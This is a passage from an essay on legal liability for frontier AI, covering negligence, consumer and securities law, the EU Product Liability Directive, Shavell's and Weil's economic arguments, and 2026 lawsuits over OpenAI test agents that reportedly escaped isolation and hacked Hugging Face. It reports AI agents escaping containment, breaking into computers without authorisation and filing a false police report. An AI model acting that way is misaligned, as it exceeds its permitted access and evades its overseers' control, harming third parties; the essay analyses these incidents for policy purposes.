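Courts will also differ in how they treat standards. Negligence law and the law on defective products both vary from state to state, and the latter may not cover AI models. In 2023 Pennsylvania's supreme court upheld a ruling that kept a scaffold maker from telling a jury that its product met industry standards. The case concerned a defective product rather than negligence, and it shows how much can depend on the type of claim.

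Few cases about frontier models have reached judgment, so nobody knows how courts will treat the NIST framework. Most injury claims settle before judgment, and those that don't can take years. For now, the framework's main legal effect is probably on the advice companies get from their lawyers. The prospect of a long lawsuit can change a company's behaviour even if it expects to win.

### Promises that people rely on

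A company can also take on a duty it didn't have before. The US Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse on an island off the Gulf coast, but it ran one, and ships relied on the light. When the light failed and a barge ran aground, the Supreme Court held in 1955 that the government could be liable for not maintaining the light. Under the general rule, someone who undertakes to protect others must use reasonable care if carelessness would increase the danger or if people have relied on the protection.

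A developer might offer to warn hospitals whenever it finds that its models can exploit a flaw in their software, and the hospitals might then stop paying for their own warning service. If the developer later drops the scheme without telling them, a hospital attacked through such a flaw has a good claim, because it relied on the promise. Most safety commitments, however, are made to the world at large, and the victim of an engineered virus will probably never have read the developer's safety framework, let alone relied on it. Some courts also require that the company did more than make a promise, for instance that it began to carry it out.

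Contract law is narrower still. Promises companies make at a White House ceremony aren't normally contracts with the public, because the public gives nothing in return. A business customer can write a safety framework into its purchase agreement, but the developer's standard terms usually limit its liability, and outsiders can rarely sue under the agreement.

The federal government has a stronger remedy than most customers. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that lies about meeting a condition of payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. If agencies made a safety standard a condition of buying AI, as Thomas proposes, a company that pretended to meet it could owe the same.

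### Consumer protection and securities law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices before anyone gets hurt. It has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. This is how the United States came to enforce privacy policies, many of which companies had published voluntarily. If a company wrote that it didn't share customers' data and then shared it, the FTC could treat the policy as deceptive.

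The Federal Trade Commission usually responds to a first offence by ordering the company to change its conduct, and the large fines are for violating that order. Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. State attorneys general enforce similar consumer protection laws, which matters while the federal government prefers self-regulation.

Some AI commitments are specific enough to support a deception claim. If xAI said that a model lied less than half the time on the MASK test, and the true figure was 60%, the statement would be false. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to disprove. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, since a company that breaks it may have meant it at the time. Anthropic openly replaced its promise to pause training, which would be difficult to call deception. A company that kept advertising such a promise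 after privately abandoning it would be much more vulnerable to a claim. The FTC would also have to show that customers cared about the statement, which is easier for one about a chatbot's effect on children than for one in a document about biological weapons.

Once a developer sells shares to the public, securities law can require it to pay damages to buyers for a material misstatement in its offering documents, even if it believed the statement. A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that an opinion can also mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undermine its basis. If Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI had sped up its research had appeared in an offering document, investors could have asked whether the company should have included the uncertainty that it described only in private.

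The BP oil spill shows the limits of this protection. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, shareholders sued over what BP had previously said about its safety programme. A federal court let some of those claims proceed but refused to let shareholders bring them as a class action, partly because some investors might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk. An appeals court upheld that refusal in 2015. Securities law also compensates only investors, for a fall in the share price. It does not compensate fishermen harmed by an oil spill or the victims of an AI disaster, though it may make executives more careful about what they say.

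### When the standard-setter pays

The organisation that wrote a standard can also be liable, as New Jersey's supreme court held in a case about infected blood.

William Snyder contracted HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in August 1984. No direct test for the virus was available. Blood banks could have used a substitute, such as a test for past hepatitis B infection, which was common among the people most at risk of AIDS. Federal disease experts had recommended substitute tests in January 1983, and Stanford's hospital began using one later that year. The American Association of Blood Banks, which set the industry's standards, declined to recommend them, arguing that they would cost too much and exclude too many healthy donors.

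In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks*, a jury found the association 30% responsible and ordered it to pay $405,000 of Snyder's $1.35 million in damages. Pollock (1996), writing for the majority, upheld the verdict even though the association had never handled the blood. Pollock reasoned that it had dominated standard-setting for years and had invited hospitals and patients to rely on it. An official at the blood bank that supplied Snyder's hospital called the association's standards "the Bible of the blood center" and testified that the bank would have adopted a test if the association had recommended one. New Jersey accepted the association's inspections in place of its own.

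The association argued that it should have the same protection from lawsuits as a government agency, since it did much the same job. Pollock disagreed because no statute had created the association and it answered only to its members. He contrasted it with the National Association of Securities Dealers, the predecessor of FINRA, which a federal court had given immunity when it disciplined its members because Congress had authorised it to do so. Justice Garibaldi, the sole dissenter, would have made the blood association liable only if it had acted in bad faith.

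This distinction matters for the competing AI proposals. A self-regulatory body on the FINRA model, with powers granted by Congress, might be immune for at least some of its decisions. The Standards Authority that three AI companies are founding on their own would look more like the blood association. It may not dominate the field at first, because its early assessments probably won't cover every major developer. But if governments start to accept its certificates in place of their own checks, as New Jersey did with the blood association's, the argument that people rely on it becomes much stronger.

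Other courts may not follow New Jersey. In 1995 Britain's House of Lords held that a ship inspection society owed no duty to the owners of cargo lost when a ship it had passed as seaworthy sank. The decision depended partly on an international convention that limited what shipowners had to pay, and the case involved the loss of metal rather than lives.

### The European route

In Europe, a victim may soon be able to rely on a breach of a safety rule without proving carelessness. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The law firm Covington (2025) explains that it covers software, including AI, and that manufacturers are also liable for defects that arise after the sale while the product is still under their control, for example because they failed to provide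 a security update.

The victim normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. According to a summary by the European Parliament, courts will presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage the victim suffered. According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, they will also presume one if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence or if the product obviously malfunctions in normal use. In each case the manufacturer can try to prove that the product was not defective. A court may also presume causation if the damage is typical of the defect.

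Only mandatory requirements trigger the presumption, so breaking a voluntary promise isn't enough. But a victim could use a breach of the EU's voluntary code of practice as evidence that the developer had broken the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. A court would still have to decide whether this duty is a product safety requirement and whether it was meant to prevent the damage in question.

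The directive leaves some large gaps for catastrophic harm:

- ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will answer for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.
- Businesses can't claim under the directive, so it would not help a company whose network an AI agent destroyed.
- At least nine countries plan to keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, given the scientific knowledge at the time. This could protect a developer whose model had a dangerous ability that no existing test could reveal. Finland doesn't allow the defence.

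Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands aimed to adopt their laws in the autumn. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Until a country passes its law, a victim there generally can't use the directive against a private company and has to rely on the older national rules.

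The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Developers replace their best models every few months, so models released before that date will soon matter less. Models that cause harm before release are a bigger problem, because the directive concerns products that a company has put on the market or into service.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims who sue under national fault-based law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume that a company that refused had breached its duty of care. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

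*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an October debate in the European Parliament in which Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development too. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer, an incident that has also led to lawsuits. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The Act lets regulators fine a company, but it doesn't compensate the company's victims. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei also discussed how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a model.

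### Does legal weight discourage good promises?

If courts can use a company's promises against it, its lawyers may advise it to promise less or to write more vaguely. The most useful commitments are most at risk, because a precise promise that goes beyond industry practice is the easiest to prove broken. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a developer might also avoid investigating or recording a risk, for fear that the record will help a victim prove negligence. In Snyder's case, the blood association worried that fear of lawsuits would push standard-setters into adopting ill-conceived standards. Pollock answered that the danger from AIDS outweighed this concern, which settles the case but doesn't show that the worry was unfounded.

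Silence does little to protect a developer from negligence claims, because a developer that promises nothing still owes reasonable care. A court can judge its conduct by what other developers do or, as in the *Hooper* case, by what they should have done. Under deception and securities law, however, a company that says less usually does reduce its risk.

When a company's rulebook demands more than the law does, American courts often let a jury see it but don't treat it as the legal standard of care, because a railway that tells its drivers to go slower than the speed limit shouldn't be worse off for it. Federal courts won't accept repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, for much the same reason. If judges treat safety frameworks like company rulebooks, ambitious promises become less risky but lose some of the legal force that Kierans and colleagues hope for.

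Kierans and colleagues reply that good records protect careful developers by letting them show that they took care. They cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that thorough documentation of how an operator manages risk could significantly reduce its liability. This is reassuring for a developer whose records show that it tested thoroughly and acted on the results. But the developer with the strongest reason not to keep records is one that finds a danger and releases the model anyway, and records showing this would not reassure it.

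Legislatures can deal with that company more directly. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that they could require developers to investigate and document risks, treat this as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for certain risks. Under strict liability, a developer gains little by staying ignorant, because it pays for the harm regardless of what its records contain. Lawmakers could also let companies use compliance with a standard as a defence.

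It is hard to tell how much the fear of lawsuits has affected AI companies so far. When developers weakened their commitments, they mainly cited competitors as the reason. Large developers in California also can no longer respond to legal risk by publishing nothing, because the state now requires them to publish a safety framework, though their lawyers can still make it vague.

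## How liability deters harm, and why it weakens as harm grows

Because a lawsuit comes after the accident, liability protects the public mainly by giving AI developers a reason to spend money on safety beforehand. How much they spend depends on how much they expect to pay, which for the largest accidents can be a small fraction of the harm.

### How expected damages lead to care

Suppose a developer runs tests in which AI agents try to break into computers, and an agent that escaped would do $2 billion of damage. The developer can hire people to monitor the tests. The table gives the developer's yearly costs if it has to pay for the damage from any escape.

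| Spending on monitoring | Chance of an escape | Expected damages | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | $20 million | $20 million |
| $4 million | 0.5% | $10 million | $14 million |
| $8 million | 0.2% | $4 million | $12 million |
| $12 million | 0.15% | $3 million | $15 million |

The developer spends $8 million on monitoring because that minimizes its total cost. This is also the best level for society, since spending another $4 million would prevent only $1 million of expected damage. A regulator would need the figures in the table to order the right amount of monitoring, but under liability only the developer needs them.

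The developer spends $8 million on monitoring under either strict liability or negligence. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $4 million in damages. Under negligence, suppose the court regards $8 million of monitoring as reasonable, roughly as it would under the Hand formula. The developer then owes nothing if it spends that much, but if it spent only $4 million, it would expect to pay another $10 million in damages.

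Negligence and strict liability differ in how much risky activity they allow, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980. Suppose each round of tests leaves $4 million of expected damage even with good monitoring, and successive rounds are worth $10 million, $7 million, $5 million, $3 million and $1 million to the developer after its spending on care. Under negligence, a careful developer doesn't pay for the remaining damage, so it runs all five rounds. Under strict liability it does pay, so it stops after three. The last two rounds would have earned it $4 million while exposing other people to $8 million of expected damage. Courts could in principle call the extra rounds negligent, but they usually consider how carefully a company acted, not how often.

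Strict liability can also discourage worthwhile activity. If the fourth round would teach outside researchers something worth $5 million to them, society would gain from it, but the developer can't charge for that benefit and so won't run the test. The law professor Weil (2024) argues in *The limits of liability* that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties bear most of the risk. This is probably right for a commercial chatbot, but less so for a model that produces published science.

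### The judgment-proof problem

The table applies only if the developer can pay $2 billion. In a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell analysed what happens when a company can't pay.

Suppose a company's AI models have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, and a precaution costing $100 million a year would cut that chance to 0.05%. The expected loss would fall from $1 billion to $500 million a year, so society would gain $500 million a year from a precaution that costs $100 million. But a company with $50 billion in assets can't lose more than $50 billion, so its own expected loss would fall only from $50 million to $25 million a year. The precaution would cost the company $100 million a year and save it $25 million, so the company doesn't take the precaution.

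A larger disaster widens the gap. If the loss were $10 trillion, the same precaution would be worth $5 billion a year to society but still only $25 million to the company. Once a loss exceeds everything the company owns, further harm doesn't increase the company's incentive to prevent it.

Under strict liability, the company would need at least $200 billion in assets before this precaution paid for itself. Google's parent company has far more than that, so the problem is worse for developers with fewer assets. Negligence does slightly better if courts make a careless company pay for every such accident and excuse a careful one completely. Taking the precaution then removes the company's whole $50 million expected loss, so the precaution would pay for itself at $100 billion in assets. Our company has less than that, so it still wouldn't take the precaution.

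Actual incentives may be weaker still. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, and a large company could put its riskiest experiments in a subsidiary with few assets. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes find ways to limit damages for very large harms, because they regard "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability as unfair or bad for society. Legislatures can increase the money available for compensation by requiring insurance or making the whole industry share the cost, though a trillion-dollar loss would strain either arrangement.

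### Harms that lawsuits miss

A developer also pays nothing if its victims can't prove that its model hurt them. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI model to help steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Even a victim who knows may have to work out whether to blame the original developer, a company that modified the model or the company that ran it.

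In the monitoring example, suppose victims could prove only a fifth of the damage. Expected damages with no monitoring would fall from $20 million to $4 million, and the developer would do best to spend nothing on monitoring. Courts could in theory fix this by multiplying damages by five in the cases victims win, but they rarely know how many cases they have missed.

When a criminal misuses an AI system, it is harder to prove that the developer caused the harm. Even if a court accepts that the misuse was foreseeable, the developer may not have to pay for much of the damage. In many American states, a defendant pays only in proportion to its share of the blame. If a jury finds a hacker 80% responsible and the developer 20%, the victim of a $100 million attack can collect $20 million from the developer, and probably very little from the hacker. This gives the developer less reason to build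 safeguards against hackers.

Courts cannot assign liability for some harms because the causal chain is too long. Weil gives the example of a leading developer that publishes details of how it trained a model. Slower rivals catch up, and the leaders respond by moving faster and taking less care. The publication may have made a disaster more likely, but Weil thinks it would be neither feasible nor appropriate to hold the developer liable for it. Election interference is also unlikely to lead to a successful claim, because the people it harms usually suffer no injury or property damage that a court could value.

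National borders also make liability harder to enforce. A French court can order a foreign developer to pay its French victims, but it may be unable to collect if the developer has no assets in France. Strict rules in one country can also push development into another. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes how uncertain even small cases are. When an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal, it was unclear which country's courts and laws applied. Tran also imagines a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives patients false information, they can sue the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

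Tran draws on nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries and financial crises for ways to spread such losses across countries, including strict liability and pooled compensation funds, but doesn't propose a specific scheme. Governments are unlikely to agree on one soon because they are competing over AI. A compensation fund would also help victims more than it would deter harm, unless careless developers paid more into it.

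Governments are hard to deter with damages. Many are immune from lawsuits by default, and Weil notes that officials respond more to political than financial pressure. If a government took over the leading AI companies, liability would have much less influence on their behavior.

Liability also gives developers too little incentive to fund safety research that helps everyone. Suppose a $50 million project would find a better way to contain AI agents and save each of five developers $20 million in expected damages. The project is worth $100 million to the industry, but no developer gains enough to pay for it alone, and each would rather wait and copy the result. Economists call such research a public good, because many companies can use the same idea at once and it is hard to keep secret. Weil favours funding it through prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy. Developers could also share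 the cost, as some already do with safety work through the Frontier Model Forum.

A developer can ignore expected damages from human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue and no court would be left to make it pay.

### Weil's remedy: punitive damages for near misses

Weil wants to make developers pay for such disasters in advance. He proposes combining strict liability with punitive damages, which are damages beyond what the victim lost. A court would add punitive damages when a developer's model caused a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. The developer would then pay for the risk before a disaster could bankrupt it or shut down the courts.

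To see how a court would set the amount, suppose that releasing a model creates a 1-in-200,000 chance of $1 trillion in losses that the developer could never pay. The expected uncompensable loss is $5 million. The same weakness in the model also creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that the developer can pay for, such as an agent that escapes and does $20 million of damage. If that accident happens, the added damages are

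$5 million ÷ (1/1,000) = $5 billion

Before the release, the developer faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying an extra $5 billion, an expected cost of $5 million. That equals the expected loss it was imposing on everyone else, so the developer in effect pays the full expected cost of the risk even though the trillion-dollar disaster never happens.

Punitive damages could change the company's decision in the earlier example. With $50 billion in assets, it can't cover $950 billion of a $1 trillion loss, so its expected uncompensable loss is $950 million a year. If a related smaller accident has a 5% chance each year, the punitive damages for that accident are $950 million ÷ 0.05, or $19 billion, which the company can pay. Suppose the $100 million precaution halves the chance of both the disaster and the smaller accident. It then saves the company $475 million a year in expected punitive damages,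 on top of the $25 million it saved before. The total of $500 million equals society's gain, so the company takes the precaution.

This works only if smaller accidents are common enough. If the related accident had a 1% chance each year instead of 5%, the added damages would have to be $95 billion, almost twice what the company owns, so the company would be judgment-proof again.

### Objections to the proposal

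American law would obstruct Weil's proposal. Courts usually award punitive damages only against a defendant who behaved maliciously or recklessly, while Weil would have them apply to careful developers too. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that an award of more than about nine times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. The $5 billion in the example is 250 times the $20 million of damage. The Court has also forbidden juries to punish a defendant directly for harming people who aren't part of the case. One precedent is encouraging for Weil. In 1993 the Court upheld punitive damages of 526 times the victim's loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm if it had worked, but that defendant had acted in bad faith. A statute could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but the constitutional limits would still apply.

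Strict liability would also face some resistance. Judges can apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, and they consider the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Only a few companies train frontier models, which helps the argument for treating this work as abnormally dangerous. But Van der Merwe and colleagues find that courts are reluctant to add activities to this category, and that they rarely hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object once it has left the manufacturer's control. That would especially hinder cases about open models, whose developers give up control as soon as people download the weights.

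The calculation also needs two probabilities that nobody knows. If the court underestimates the chance of the disaster tenfold, the developer pays $500 million instead of $5 billion, and if it overestimates the chance tenfold, the developer pays $50 billion. The accident gives the court evidence that wasn't available beforehand, but the court can't learn from one escape how often an escaped agent would shut down a national power grid. A large underestimate could leave developers with too little reason to take care, and a large overestimate could drive a useful model off the market.

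Developers might also prevent only the smaller accidents. In the first example, a filter that stopped the $20 million accident would save the developer all $5 million in expected punitive damages, even if it left the trillion-dollar risk unchanged. Weil's remedy works best for precautions, such as isolating test machines, that make both kinds of accident less likely.

A developer facing a $5 billion award over a $20 million accident would have a strong reason to hide it. It could offer the victim $100 million to settle quietly, and most victims would accept. Regulators and competitors would then lose the chance to learn from the near miss. Mandatory incident reporting would help if the penalty for concealment were large enough to offset the savings from a quiet settlement.

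Weil concedes that some catastrophes may come without warning. A terrorist who uses a model to design a virus may succeed before anyone has caused a smaller outbreak in the same way, so courts would have had no earlier case in which to award the damages. He also recognises that a race in which the winner takes most of the market could distort developers' decisions in ways that liability doesn't fully correct. He is still "as optimistic as anyone" about liability and wants it to be the centrepiece of AI governance.

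### Liability and regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law (the law of negligence and strict liability) an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. If they had to choose, they would probably prefer regulation to tort law, because a regulator can make a developer take precautions against a loss that would bankrupt the developer. A rule requiring the $100 million precaution works equally well for a company with $50 billion and one with $5 trillion, as long as the regulator checks compliance and can impose a penalty the company can pay.

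They still want both liability and regulation. Courts can judge a new technology case by case while an agency struggles to update its rules. Lobbyists may find it harder to influence many courts in many states than one agency, although industries have often persuaded legislatures to limit lawsuits. The prospect of damages on top of fines also discourages developers from breaking rules that an agency finds hard to check. Courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care, so a developer has reason to keep working on safety after it meets the legal minimum.

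Van der Merwe and colleagues differ from Weil mainly over which tool to rely on most, since he also wants other policies where liability fails. Liability has advantages for accidents a developer can pay for, because it uses knowledge that the developer has and a regulator often lacks. For a trillion-dollar loss, Weil's version depends on damages that American courts don't currently award and on near misses that may never happen. Regulation has serious problems too, but it can take effect without a catastrophe or a near miss, so van der Merwe and colleagues have the better argument for the largest risks.

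### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On 29 September, a New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), the suit appeared to be the first public case to try to hold a developer liable for harm by its own rogue systems.

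LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission. It sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over unlawful or unfair business practices if they themselves lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim isn't hopeless, but OpenAI can dispute whether a legal group had to respond to an attack on someone else's servers.

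OpenAI can't avoid liability simply by blaming the agents. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, passed as AB 316 and in effect since January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such defendants can't argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

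This rule removes one excuse without making developers strictly liable. A plaintiff still has to prove everything else, and a defendant can still argue, for instance, that nobody could have foreseen the harm. In LASST's case the hardest element to prove is probably knowledge. Even if OpenAI can't say that the agents acted alone, LASST still has to show that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's argument that people at OpenAI either knew or were wilfully blind. LASST points out that OpenAI had turned off the agents' cybersecurity safeguards and given them tasks they couldn't solve in the intended way. That sounds reckless, but a court may decide that being reckless about an escape doesn't amount to knowing about a break-in. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

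LASST wants an injunction rather than damages. The court order would forbid OpenAI to access computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hoped this would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. An injunction avoids the judgment-proof problem because a court can enforce it before a disaster, instead of having to collect a trillion dollars afterwards. But an order not to hack mostly repeats existing law. To prevent another escape, a judge would have to specify how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its agents, then supervise the work for years. Few judges are equipped for that, though a court can appoint an expert to help.

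California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. It wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations and pay $2,500 per violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's company and its foundation.

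The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 incidents public. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total just $400,000. California courts can instead count the people a company misled, which could make the penalties very large because so many people use ChatGPT. The possible penalties therefore depend more on what OpenAI told its customers than on how much damage its agents did.

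OpenAI's own policies and public statements are central to the state's case. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state can use those policies to show that OpenAI's description of its safeguards was misleading, without having to persuade the court that they were the legal standard of care. It also cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that the breach was foreseeable. Both uses support the concern that a company's safety documents will help the people who sue it.

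The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not directly under SB 53. The breach was also far smaller than the catastrophes SB 53 defines. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he listed what the company has done since July, such as publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He also said OpenAI takes the problem seriously and will keep working with the attorney general. The state disputes that account of OpenAI's cooperation, complaining that the company answered its subpoena mostly with public information,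 blog posts and redacted documents, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Pusateri's point about other companies is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but a weaker legal defence, because a whole industry can be careless, as the *Hooper* ruling established. Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, did sue the wider industry in November, bringing an unfair competition case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The filing, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites incidents involving more than one developer's agents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian health database. These plaintiffs also want only an injunction.

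None of these suits directly tests whether the prospect of compensating victims makes developers more careful. Hugging Face, the obvious victim, is not a party to LASST's case. A Florida suit may test the ordinary liability rules sooner. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes ten claims that the state filed in June, including negligence and strict liability. The state seeks damages as well as penalties. The suit concerns ChatGPT's effects on the public, so even a clear ruling would not settle how courts should treat an agent that escapes from a laboratory.

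### Proposals in Congress

The breach also prompted federal proposals to make such suits easier. On 7 October Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, published a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct). Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them. Third parties are the right people to help, since they would suffer most of the harm in a catastrophe. But the draft was published for comment, and Trahan had not yet introduced it as a bill.

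Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have gone further, introducing a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). The bill includes criminal as well as civil liability. Criminal penalties could deter executives even when their company is judgment-proof, because they can go to prison even if the company has no money left. The bill's prospects are uncertain, since Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

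Making it easier to sue would raise the damages developers expect to pay for accidents they can afford. It would do little to deter an accident that causes a trillion dollars in losses, because a developer with $50 billion could still lose only $50 billion.

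## Combining liability with regulation: legal floors and safe harbours

American drug companies have to test a new medicine before selling it, and patients can often still sue if it harms them. Carmakers and chemical companies also face both safety rules and lawsuits. A legislature that writes safety rules for AI therefore has to decide whether to let victims win lawsuits against companies that followed every rule, or to protect those companies so that more of them follow the rules.

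### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it might never be sued, and what each system costs to run.

Frontier developers usually know more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability. They have the test results and usage logs, and can tell which precautions are cheap. But their advantage is smaller than a factory owner's, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. An agency may also know things no single developer knows, such as what intelligence services have learned about terrorists' plans or what other developers have reported in confidence. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) showed that a regulator with such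 knowledge can correct for companies that underestimate a danger.

A company can't pay more than it owns, which favours regulation over liability for the largest losses. A company's chance of escaping a suit also varies with the type of harm. Hugging Face could trace its intruders to OpenAI, but someone who falls ill from an engineered virus may never learn that a model helped to design it. The difficulty of tracing harm to a model favours regulation for most kinds of criminal misuse.

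Enforcing negligence law costs less than regulation in one respect, because a court examines a company's conduct only after an accident, while a regulator must also check companies that never have one. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2013) treats this as a built-in advantage of negligence. The saving matters little for frontier AI because there are so few companies to inspect. If inspecting ten developers cost $10 million each per year, the programme would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points.

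Lawsuits are also expensive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in American injury cases. The rest goes mainly to lawyers and administration. Under the federal programme for vaccine injuries, victims receive about 85%.

Three of the four tests therefore favour regulation for a catastrophe, and the developer's knowledge is the main argument for liability. Liability does much better when victims can trace an accident to the developer and the developer can afford the damages.

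### Why a floor and a lawsuit can work together

Shavell's 1983 model covers companies that must both meet a minimum standard and pay for the harm they cause. Suppose two developers each have a yearly accident chance of 1 divided by their spending on care in millions of dollars, so spending $10 million leaves a 10% chance and spending $50 million leaves 2%. An accident would do $100 million of damage at developer A and $4.9 billion at developer B. The total of spending and expected damage is lowest if A spends $10 million and B spends $70 million. A regulator that can't tell the two apart has to set a single standard, and the best one is $50 million, which is far too high for A and too low for B.

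The table shows the results in millions of dollars. The total adds both companies' spending to the damage expected from their accidents.

| Policy | A spends | B spends | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 10 | 70 | 160 |
| Regulation alone | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Liability alone, if 64% of accidents lead to payment | 8 | 56 | 164 |
| That liability plus a $10 million standard | 10 | 56 | 163.5 |
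| Liability alone, if 4% of accidents lead to payment | 2 | 14 | 416 |
| That liability plus a $50 million standard | 50 | 50 | 200 |

When most accidents lead to payment, B spends more than A because it has more to lose. The regulator can then lower the standard from $50 million to $10 million, since only A still needs it. When almost no accidents lead to payment, the threat of a lawsuit adds nothing, so the regulator has to rely entirely on the standard. Harm from an untraceable virus is probably closer to this second case.

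Shavell's argument depends on companies escaping some of the damages. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson's *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990) gives a reason to combine liability with regulation even when a company can pay all damages and its victims always sue. Under negligence, the company may not know how much care a court will require.

In the model from their 1987 working paper, this uncertainty has two opposite effects. Extra care makes accidents less costly, but the company benefits only when a court would have found it negligent, so it has too little reason to take care. Extra care also makes a finding of negligence less likely, which can give the company too much reason to take care. The second effect is larger if the company is only slightly unsure, so it takes too much care, but the first is larger if it is very unsure, so it takes too little.

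Suppose a developer expects $18 million of damage if it spends $10 million on care, $5 million if it spends $20 million and $4.5 million if it spends $21 million. The combined cost of care and damage is lowest when it spends $20 million. If the developer thinks a court is equally likely to require $19 million or $21 million, it spends $21 million to be sure of avoiding liability.

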